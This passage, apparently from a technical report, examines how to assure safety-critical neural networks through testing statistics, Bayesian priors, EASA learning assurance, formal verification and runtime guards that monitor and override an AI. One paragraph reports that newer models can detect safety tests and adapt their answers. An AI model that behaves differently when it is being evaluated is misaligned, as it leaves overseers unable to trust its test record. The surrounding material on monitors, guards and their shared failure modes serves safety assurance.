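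Engineers can also build several versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test the combined system, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

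None of this depends on how the software was made, so it also applies to neural networks. *CUBICS* (2026), which covers machine-learning components in vehicles, still says that counting miles driven is an impractical way to show that catastrophic events are rare.

### Starting with confidence in the design

Aircraft do meet their targets, so their makers must have evidence besides testing. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with test results. An assessor begins with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in.

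Littlewood and Strigini first consider an assessor with no opinion about the failure rate. After n hours without a failure, this assessor's probability of another t clean hours is

n / (n + t).

After n failure-free hours, the probability of n more is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours support only even odds of a thousand more. The probability of 10n more failure-free hours is 1/11, or about 9%, and the assessor can be 95% sure only of the next n/19 hours.

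An assessor who has examined the design knows something about how likely it is to fail, but few engineers could justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that inventing one adds assumptions nobody can defend, and that these strongly affect the answer when the tests contain few failures or none. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior they can justify. The method then gives the least favourable result among all the complete priors that agree with that part.

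Bloomfield and Rushby give an example. Suppose that the design work leaves the assessor 95% confident that the system contains no fault. The other 5% covers systems with a fault that causes failures at an unknown rate. If the fault causes frequent failures, n hours of testing would probably have revealed it. If it causes failures extremely rarely, it will probably not matter in the next 10n hours. The worst case is in between, at about one failure every 4n hours. A system with such a fault has a 78% chance of surviving the test and a 6% chance of surviving all 11n hours. The probability of 10n more clean hours, given a clean test, is therefore at least

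(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.06) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78) ≈ 0.96.

This is why Bloomfield and Rushby say that n clean hours make another 10n likely, where the assessor with no opinion could give only a 9% chance. But the assessor was already 95% confident before any testing, and the clean run added about one percentage point. The same calculation with weaker starting points gives much weaker conclusions:

| Confidence before testing that there is no fault | Lowest probability of 10n more clean hours |
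|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case predictions of this kind for future operation without failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the testing further by "bootstrapping". The aviation target covers a fleet's whole lifetime, about 10⁹ hours, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so confidence in perhaps 10⁵ failure-free hours is enough to start. With the tenfold multiplier, this takes 10⁴ hours of testing, or about six weeks on ten copies. If the year passes without a failure, its 10⁵ hours support a claim about the next 10⁶, and so on as the fleet grows.

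The safety engineer Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when it starts from justified confidence in the design. They concede that early passengers face a higher risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable at every stage. Whether it is tolerable depends on the prior. In the example above, the worst-case chance of a failure in the first 10⁵ hours is nearly 4%, which is high if the failure would destroy an aircraft. A regulator would need either much more than 95% confidence or other protections against that outcome.

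### Why a learned system rarely earns that confidence

In conventional engineering, much of the 95% comes from examining the design, which engineers cannot yet do well enough for a neural network. Another possible source is a record of success with the same development method, where "success" means a product that met its very high reliability target, but this builds confidence slowly. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row. The projects must also be similar, which is hard to argue for neural networks when the architecture, data and training method change from one to the next.

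A claim that the system has no faults is also implausible for most learned systems. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) cite a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors. They take such results as a reason to assume that a classifier's failure probability has a lower bound above zero. The assessor can still claim to be, say, 90% confident that the failure probability is below some target. This prior is more believable, but that confidence can collapse after one mistake.

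In their example, an assessor starts 90% confident that a vehicle's safety monitor fails less than about once in 10¹⁰ classifications. After a long run without failures, the assessor's worst-case confidence in a somewhat looser bound rises to 95%. Then the monitor raises one false alarm. Suppose the assessor has justified a lower limit on the total failure probability, but not separate limits for false alarms and missed dangers. The prior then allows for the possibility that a good monitor never raises false alarms and that all its rare failures are missed dangers. If so, the false alarm proves that this monitor is not good. The assessor's worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no finite number of later successes can restore it.

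The assessor can recover after a finite run without failures by justifying a separate floor for each kind of failure. An assessor who knows that a failure occurred, but not which kind, can also recover. A less detailed record can therefore lead to a more favourable conclusion, so Salako and Muhammad warn against assuming that coarse data always makes an assessment more cautious.

Zhao and colleagues think the simple safety subsystems around a learned component, such as a subsystem that brings a vehicle to a safe stop, are a better source of prior confidence. If these subsystems contain no machine learning, engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The resulting confidence applies to the whole system rather than to the network.

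### What the tests must be like

All these calculations rely on assumptions about the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby think these assumptions are very hard to meet, even for a target of one in 1,000, where the number of tests is manageable.

The tests have to be a random sample of the cases the system will handle in use. The contouring network in the earlier example misplaced the spinal cord in 5% of patients with altered anatomy and in 0.01% of the rest. A random sample of 2,995 patients would include about 30 with altered anatomy, and the network would have a one-in-six chance of passing without a mistake. If it passed, the hospital could correctly claim an average error rate below one in 1,000, although the network would still misplace the spinal cord in one in 20 patients with altered anatomy. To support the same claim for that group, the hospital would need 2,995 mistake-free results from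 such patients, and it would have to see roughly 300,000 patients to find that many.

Even a representative sample of test cases represents only one environment. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same software varies considerably between users, and that they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) similarly criticises current AI evaluations because they often fail to reflect how people use the systems, and it asks regulators to expect testing in the context of use.

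Someone must also judge each answer correctly. If the radiologists who check the X-ray program overlook half of its mistakes, 2,995 tests with no detected failures support a failure-rate bound of one in 500, not one in 1,000. If the reference diagnoses are wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect program will appear to fail about 30 times in 2,995 tests.

When a system prompts someone to act, it may be impossible to observe whether the action was needed. If a vehicle's monitor applies the brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how researchers use recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and caution that the result depends on the simulation. The same problem would arise with the airline's diversion adviser, because nobody sees how a diverted flight would have ended at its original destination.

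Test cases can easily seem more independent than they are. A set of 3,000 images might come from 300 patients with ten images each. If the network tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the hospital has effectively done about 300 tests, and finding no errors supports a bound of only one in 100. Successive readings from a reactor's sensors during one simulated fault are related in the same way. Salako and Muhammad call independence between successive classifications an approximation at best.

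The future also has to resemble the past, so past evidence no longer applies after a software update, a new scanner or a change in the patients unless someone can show that the change does not matter. Evidence from a different setting gives only limited help. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a vehicle that moves to a new setting with fewer difficult situations. The assessor starts with 80% confidence that the vehicle meets its engineering target. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, the assessor's confidence in a looser required bound is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%. More driving in the old setting would hardly raise it further, because the limit depends on the assessor's initial beliefs.

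OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers its evaluators expect, so even a long test record without failures is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

### A proposed certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to issue statistical certificates for neural networks. A public authority would first set a tolerable failure probability, δ, and a range of input variations (such as glare or sensor noise), ε, that the network must withstand. The developer would then test whether the network meets the limit. The test doesn't require access to the network's weights, so an outside body could repeat it.

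A method called RoMA starts with an input that the network classifies correctly. It generates many random variations of that input within ε and records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer for each variation. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If they do, it uses the curve to calculate how often a variation would make the network choose a wrong answer. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for a random set of correctly classified inputs in one category, such as images with a pedestrian, and averages the results. It then adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true one. The network receives its certificate if the total is no higher than δ.

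The certificate covers less than the "true failure rate" that Levy and Perl promise. gRoMA starts from inputs that the network gets right, so an X-ray with a tumour that the network already misses would never enter the calculation. The certificate puts an upper bound on how often small disturbances turn right answers into wrong ones, which is useful but leaves out other mistakes. Levy and Perl also exclude unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks, and warn that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

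The normal curve is also a risky basis for claims about very rare events. In Levy and Perl's test of a language model with random typing errors, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44%, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. The estimate is good, but the gap of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. The scores in such tests often fail the normality check, and then the formal guarantee no longer holds. The developer must then either narrow ε until the scores fit the curve or count every possible variation, which is rarely feasible.

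Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an emergency braking system and a δ of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they have not yet tried it on a deployed system. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the measured failure rate is zero. The simple zero-failure bound would require about 4.6 × 10⁹ tests without a failure for the same figure. With a margin of one in 100, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 images, so the scheme is practical only for far weaker claims than the one in the example.

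The first stage is useful even without RoMA. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which depends on how much risk a society will accept and cannot be derived from measurements alone. They find that the main AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to manage risk but do not state a tolerable failure rate, and that no major jurisdiction has set one for high-risk AI. A hospital whose X-ray program passes 2,995 representative tests can claim an error rate below one in 1,000, but these rules contain no limit to compare it with.

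## Evidence from the training data and the model itself

Testing alone cannot support the strictest claims, so an assessor also needs evidence about how the system was made and how it works. For a learned system, the assessor can examine how the developers gathered the data and trained the network, try to prove mathematical statements about the finished network, or look for explanations of its outputs.

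### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "learning assurance" to mean showing that a trained network performs its intended function well enough, including on new inputs and under disturbances. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that this work is needed because a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it.

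Engineers traditionally draw the development of a system as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements to the detailed design, and the right side runs up through the checks on each level. EASA and Daedalean, a company that builds vision systems for aircraft, added a second V to make a W. As *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains, the second V covers the implementation of the trained model. For a camera system that finds the runway during landing, the steps in EASA's 2024 guidance would be roughly these:

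1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operating envelope as a set of parameters with ranges, such as distance, altitude, brightness and blur from a vibrating camera. They also set requirements for the data.
2. They collect images, label the runway in each, and divide the images into separate sets for training, validation and testing. They keep records that trace every image to its source.
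3. They choose the network's architecture and training algorithm, set performance targets, and estimate how much worse the network may do on new images.
4. They train the network, compare versions on the validation set, and repeat until one meets the targets.
5. They run that version on the test set and check how it copes with sensor noise, fog, snow and images from outside the envelope. If they then change the data or the training, they may need a new test set.
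6. They convert the frozen network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check that the converted network still behaves like the original, first on the same test set and then with the real camera.
8. They go back over the record to confirm that the data and tests covered the envelope.

Steps 6 and 7 are close to ordinary software engineering, although EASA notes that existing hardware guidance does not cover the graphics processors that many networks run on. EASA's own guidance excludes systems that keep learning in service. EASA (2026) took comments until August on a proposed new issue that adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Neither the current issue nor the proposed one is binding.

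The FAA has also examined the W-shaped process. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes a project that used Daedalean's landing system to test whether the process could meet the FAA's intent for its future certification policy.

Following the steps prevents some well-known mistakes, such as testing a network on its own training images. But it does not show what the network computes, and a good process supports a claim of a low failure rate only if similar projects have a long record of success.

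EASA wants the test set for safety-related uses to share no data points with the training and validation sets. Two consecutive video frames of the same landing would count as different data points even though they are almost identical, so developers would be wise to keep all the data from one flight in the same set, just as a hospital should with all of one patient's images.

### Whether the data cover the envelope

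Data are complete if they cover every part of the operating envelope, and representative if they cover each part in the right proportion. A set of landing images could include fog, for example, but far too little of it to be representative.

One method EASA suggests for checking completeness is to divide the range of each parameter into intervals, which cuts the envelope into cells, and then count the images in each cell. Five parameters with ten intervals each give 100,000 cells. Ten parameters give 10 billion, and nearly all will be empty. EASA's final check is for coverage of all pairs of parameters, which is much easier to achieve. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 100 combinations of intervals, so there are only 4,500 combinations to cover. But a network that fails only when low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach occur together could pass a check of every pair.

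Counting also works only for parameters that somebody has listed, so it could miss a group such as the contouring program's patients with altered anatomy. For images, EASA concedes that it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds".

EASA also describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that estimates how likely a set of data is to have come from the intended distribution. Developers need examples from outside the distribution to check it, but they can only supply the kinds they have thought of.

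EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out which methods work in practice. The final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024), describes trials on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, spotting damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The researchers identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviewed more than 80 publications and tools. No method they tested could isolate any of these factors. All the methods gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret, and the trials on speech data produced nothing useful.

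The methods can still help experts find gaps, and Galibert and colleagues call the overall results encouraging. They recommend using the operating envelope to plan data collection and the trained network's errors to find where more data are needed. But an argument that the data are complete still ultimately depends on expert judgement, whose error rate is unknown.

### A bound on performance with new data

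A network may do well on its training examples because it has learned something general, or because it has memorised them. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse the network can do on new examples from the same source.

The best-known bounds use the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who published the theory in 1971. The VC dimension of a family of models, such as all networks with a given architecture, is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can fit under every possible assignment of labels. If a family can fit any labels on the training set, even random ones, a perfect score on that set is no evidence that the model has learned anything.

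Let d be the VC dimension and N the number of training examples. In the form that EASA gives, the gap G between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in service satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

The examples must be independent random samples of the conditions in service. The VC dimension of a typical deep network is at least of the order of its number of weights, so a value of one million corresponds to a small image classifier. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

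| VC dimension | Training examples | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3 percentage points |
| 1 million | 1 million | 83 percentage points |
| 1 million | 730 million | 10 percentage points |
| 1 million | 124 billion | 1 percentage point |

The first row is useful, but in the second, a network with no training errors could be wrong on 83% of new images. Real networks usually do far better than that, because the formula has to hold for even the worst combination of data source and model in the family.

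Researchers have derived sharper bounds that account for the particular data or the training algorithm. Galibert and colleagues tried several of these bounds, which can give precise results for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights get worse as actual generalisation improves.

EASA accepts that bounds for large networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it suggests using a large separate test set to calculate a bound that does not depend on the model's complexity. This works, but it is a form of testing and has the same limits. Even a tight bound would apply only to the average over all cases.

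### How a solver proves a property

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. An engineer states a property mathematically, and a program called a solver either proves it or finds an input that violates it.

The most common property is local robustness. Take an image x₀ whose correct label is c, and let fⱼ(x) be the score that the network gives to label j. The network is robust at x₀ within ε if

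f꜀(x) > fⱼ(x) for every other label j,

for every image x in which no pixel differs from the same pixel in x₀ by more than ε.

Many networks consist of weighted sums followed by a simple function, the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 shows how a solver deals with it:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)
h₂ = max(0, x + 1)
y = h₂ − h₁

Suppose the property to prove is that y never falls below 0.9. The solver first finds that h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 1 and 2, so y is at least 1 − 1 = 0. This bound is too low to prove the property, but y never actually gets that low, because h₂ equals 1 only when x is 0, and h₁ equals 1 only when x is 1.

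The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at most 0.5, h₁ is zero and y = x + 1, which is at least 1. If x is greater than 0.5, y = (x + 1) − (2x − 1) = 2 − x, which is also at least 1. The property holds in both cases, so the solver has proved it for every x from 0 to 1. If the requirement had been that y stay above 1.2, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as x = 0, where y is 1.

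Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good solvers avoid most of the splits. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so h₂ needed no split. The best solvers also replace the plain ranges with straight lines above and below each quantity, to account for how the parts vary together.

### The collision-avoidance networks

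The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It takes its advice from large lookup tables, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce them. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

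Engineers can write safety rules for such a network because its inputs are physical quantities. For example, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This is a much stronger property than local robustness because it covers a range of distances, angles and speeds rather than only inputs close to one example.

Katz and colleagues checked ten such rules in 2017 with a solver called Reluplex. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three solvers have now settled all 186 combinations of rule and network within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the rule holds for 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. A counterexample is a specific encounter between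 two aircraft, so engineers can examine it and decide whether the network or the rule is at fault.

Within the stated range, a proof of this kind guarantees that the network never breaks the rule, however rare the circumstances, which no feasible amount of testing could do. The proof does not show that the rules are enough to prevent collisions, that the sensors supply correct inputs, or that the drone can turn in time.

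### What solvers can handle now

The competition in July 2026 included networks from many fields. These are the best results by any of its main solvers on four of the test sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Safety rules over ranges of flight conditions | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Robustness, and rules about how the estimate may change | 45 proved, 17 refuted, of 62 |
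| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same sign after small pixel changes | None proved, 36 refuted, of 45 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 | 18 proved, of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Solvers proved every property of the largest network but none for the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundredth of its size. Two of the three traffic-sign networks identify over 95% of German signs correctly on ordinary tests, so a network can be highly accurate even when many small changes to its input would produce a wrong answer.

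Developers can train networks to make their robustness easier to prove, but the networks become less accurate. One such network, trained to sort small photographs into ten categories, labeled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a solver could also prove that the label stays correct if each pixel changes by up to 2/255, or less than 1% of the brightness range. With a limit of 8/255, a similar network was correct on 57.2% of images and provably robust on 35.5%.

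These percentages are again averages over a test set. A proof about one X-ray gives no guarantee for the next patient's, because it covers only images nearly identical to the first. It also relies on a person for the correct label, so if the radiologist misread the original image, the solver may prove that the network gives the same wrong answer for every nearly identical image. Galibert and colleagues found that most currently verifiable properties are local in this way, except when the network has few inputs.

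Solvers can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues list at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for 8 of the 13 entrants. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and the fourth-place solver had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had AI write the program.

A solver called ACT reported proofs for all 200 robustness problems in a set for small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but it gave ten wrong answers on other test sets. A false proof on this set would probably have gone unnoticed, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the set, had left out most of the problems with known counterexamples. The competition's long-term goal is for every solver to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

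Rounding is another source of error. Many solvers use exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the boundary can pass on one machine and fail on another. An aircraft maker would have to verify the converted network on the aircraft's onboard computer, or prove that the differences are too small to matter.

### Explanations as evidence

Explanation methods are meant to show why a network gave a particular output. For images, they often produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to have mattered most.

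Daedalean and EASA found such methods useful for diagnosing an error. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, a network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped pylon. The explanation suggested a cause, which an ordinary test would not have done, so engineers could predict that tents and pointed roofs might also confuse the network, test it on them, and collect more suitable training images. An explanation could similarly reveal the flaw in Adelard's X-ray network by highlighting the hospital's name instead of the lungs.

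A sensible-looking explanation is much weaker evidence that a network is sound than a suspicious one is that it is flawed. Even if the map highlights a tumour, the network may be responding to an irrelevant feature at the same spot, and it may use different features for the next patient.

A saliency map may not describe the network it is meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which destroyed what the networks had learned. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, which resembled tracings of the edges in the picture. An assessor relying on these maps to approve the trained networks would have approved the random ones too.

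An assessor can therefore use explanations to find faults and choose further tests, but not to conclude that no faults remain. EASA goes somewhat further, saying that explanations during development help to show that a system has no unintended functions. This would be reasonable to infer if engineers could explain everything a network computes, rather than only selected outputs. Until they can, good explanations, like passed tests, do not rule out faults in what was not examined. Explanations also lack the statistical methods used to estimate how much a set of passed tests proves.

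### Properties that nobody can write down

The collision-avoidance rules are provable because someone could state them in terms of distance, angle and speed. Engineers could write similar rules for the reactor program, whose inputs are temperatures, pressures and flow rates. For instance, they could require that it never report normal operation while coolant pressure is falling and radiation in the building is rising.

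The most important requirement for the X-ray program is that it flag an image if and only if the image shows disease. No one can write "shows a tumour" or "shows a runway" as a formula over pixel values. Engineers can write down some consequences of these ideas, such as that slightly more noise should not change the answer, but a network could satisfy all of them and still miss a kind of tumour that was absent from its training data.

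One way around this is to have a second network generate the images. Ladner and colleagues describe a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. Researchers joined it to a network that generates the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two values for changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so engineers can state properties in terms of position and heading. Solvers proved 59 of 60 such properties and refuted the other.

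Language raises the same problem. For a filter meant to catch risky questions to medical chatbots, researchers reworded each question in several ways, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. They did the same for a filter that recognises when someone asks whether a chatbot is human. Solvers proved that the filters classify every point in the box correctly in 418 cases and found counterexamples in 662. But some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A patient may also phrase a question in a way that falls outside the box.

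The taxiway proofs likewise cover only the images the generator can draw. If it never learned to draw snow or rubber marks, the controller may fail on them despite the proofs. To apply the result to a real aircraft, someone would have to show that the generator covers everything the camera might capture, which is the same problem as showing that a dataset is complete.

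## Guarding a learned component with simpler safeguards

Nobody can yet prove that a neural network recognises every runway or every tumour. Engineers who take what Bloomfield and Rushby call the "trustworthiness perspective" try to build a stronger case that the network itself can be trusted. Those who take the "dependability perspective" place little trust in the network and surround it with simpler components that they can assure.

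### Trusting the AI or containing it

The trustworthiness perspective relies on careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination of the model. The best argument for it is that conventional programs can't do some tasks, such as telling whether an image shows a tumour. Even where a simple safeguard exists, it may act late and crudely. For example, a car's emergency system might brake hard for an obstacle that a good network would have recognised earlier and steered around. The proofs about the collision-avoidance networks also show that engineers can assure some properties of a small network directly.

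Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective, in which separate components, called guards, check the AI while it runs and can override it. Engineers can assure a simple guard by conventional methods without explaining how the network works. Engineers have long treated commercial software of uncertain origin in much the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that work that leans towards the trustworthiness perspective often fails to assess realistically how much harm a failure could do, and therefore how much confidence is needed.

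Many designs lie between the two extremes. For example, an AI-based guard might monitor the main AI, with a conventional guard backing up both. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements, and the ones they find most credible all include a conventional backup.

The quality of the AI matters even with such a backup. If a guard fails once in 10,000 demands and the AI makes one dangerous proposal a year, the guard will fail to prevent an accident about once in 10,000 years. If the AI makes one every hour, the same guard will fail nearly once a year. Engineers therefore need at least a rough upper estimate of how often the AI will make dangerous proposals.

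### How a runtime guard works

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), from the standards organisation ASTM, describes one published design, "run-time assurance", for aircraft, mainly drones. ASTM lists this 2021 edition as active; it replaced the 2017 edition.

Take a drone that an AI steers during an inspection flight and that must stay inside a block of airspace. The arrangement works as follows:

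1. The AI, which the standard calls the "complex function", proposes a speed and direction.
2. An input manager checks the data that the guard will use. It might compare the satellite position with the position implied by the drone's recent movements.
3. A safety monitor compares the drone's position and speed with a threshold set inside the boundary.
4. If the drone crosses the threshold, the monitor tells a switch to ignore the AI and take commands from a recovery function, such as a conventional autopilot that stops the drone.
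5. The monitor may return control to the AI once the AI's behaviour is acceptable again.

The threshold must leave the backup enough room to stop the drone before the boundary. If the drone flies at up to 20 metres per second, and the monitor and switch take up to one second to react, it may travel 20 metres before it begins to slow down. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres. If the position may also be wrong by 5 metres, the threshold must lie at least 75 metres inside the boundary. A smaller margin could let the backup take over too late, and a much larger one would interrupt safe flights.

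The guard protects the drone only when the monitor can detect the problem and the backup can also handle it. If the wind were too strong for the drone to stop within the assumed braking distance, the monitor would still detect that the drone had crossed the threshold, but the backup could not keep it inside the boundary.

Another advantage, according to ASTM, is that developers can upgrade the AI after certification with fewer changes to the approval. If they retrain the network but leave the guard unchanged, most of the evidence about the guard remains valid. They would still have to check that the new version does not trigger the guard more often.

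Nuclear plants already have layered protection of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that stops it if a safety parameter goes out of bounds. All three use conventional software. If an AI took over the control task, the safety claim could still depend on the shutdown system. The limitation system would need less assurance than the shutdown system because its purpose is to reduce how often emergency shutdowns occur, as they are disruptive and expensive.

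A guard can create new hazards. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simple controller that supervises a robot inspecting a nuclear store. The controller slows the robot if radiation exceeds one threshold and stops it at a higher one, ignoring operators' commands in both cases. This prevents an operator from driving the robot further into danger, but the robot may stop where radiation is high, and someone then has to retrieve it.

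### When the AI and the guard fail together

Suppose an AI fails once in 1,000 demands and its guard also fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million (10⁻⁶). But if the guard misses a tenth of the AI's failures, both fail once in 10,000 demands (0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴), a hundred times as often.

This can happen even if the AI and the guard have nothing in common except the cases they handle. If 1% of cases are difficult, and each component fails on a tenth of those and none of the rest, then each fails once in 1,000 cases overall. Even if chance alone decides which difficult cases each gets wrong, both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all cases.

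Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two components have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

With both error rates at 0.001, a correlation of only 0.1 between the errors gives a joint error rate of about 10⁻⁴. Independent errors would give 10⁻⁶. To keep the joint rate within twice that, the correlation must be no higher than about 0.001. Confirming that joint rate would take about 1.5 million tests without a joint failure.

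Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the classic evidence on shared mistakes, an experiment with 27 versions of one program. The program had to decide whether radar signals showed an incoming missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions without discussing them with one another, and each version first had to pass 200 tests. In a million further tests, six versions made no mistakes and the others were right more than 99% of the time. Two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, but if failures were independent, their individual error rates would imply only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

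About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, several programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other problems and did not conclude that using several versions was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They varied the model, the coding tool and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many had made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contained them.

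Still, when Ron and colleagues took every possible group of three programs and used the majority's answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 per million tests to 131, about a threefold improvement. Their figures imply that if the programs had failed independently, the average would have been only about 0.3 per million, an improvement of more than a thousandfold.

AI models also make similar mistakes to one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from three companies and reports an average correlation of 0.77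 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Buying the guard from another supplier may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge whether statements were true, and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. If a correlation of 0.26 applied to an AI and a guard that each fail once in 1,000 cases, their joint failure rate would be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. The models in the study made mistakes far more often than that, so the correlation could be different for rarer errors.

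A very simple guard can avoid the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can make much stronger claims if the guard is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults. A faultless guard catches every dangerous proposal, however difficult the case. If engineers are 99.9% confident that a guard is faultless, and the AI fails once in 1,000 demands, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶, even if a faulty guard would miss every failure of the AI.

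The calculation assumes that the guard is no more likely to be faulty when the AI is worse than expected. That assumption would fail if the hazard analysis overlooked the same danger for both components. 99.9% confidence is conceivable for a short program that compares a position with a boundary, but not for a second neural network.

### When the guard also needs AI

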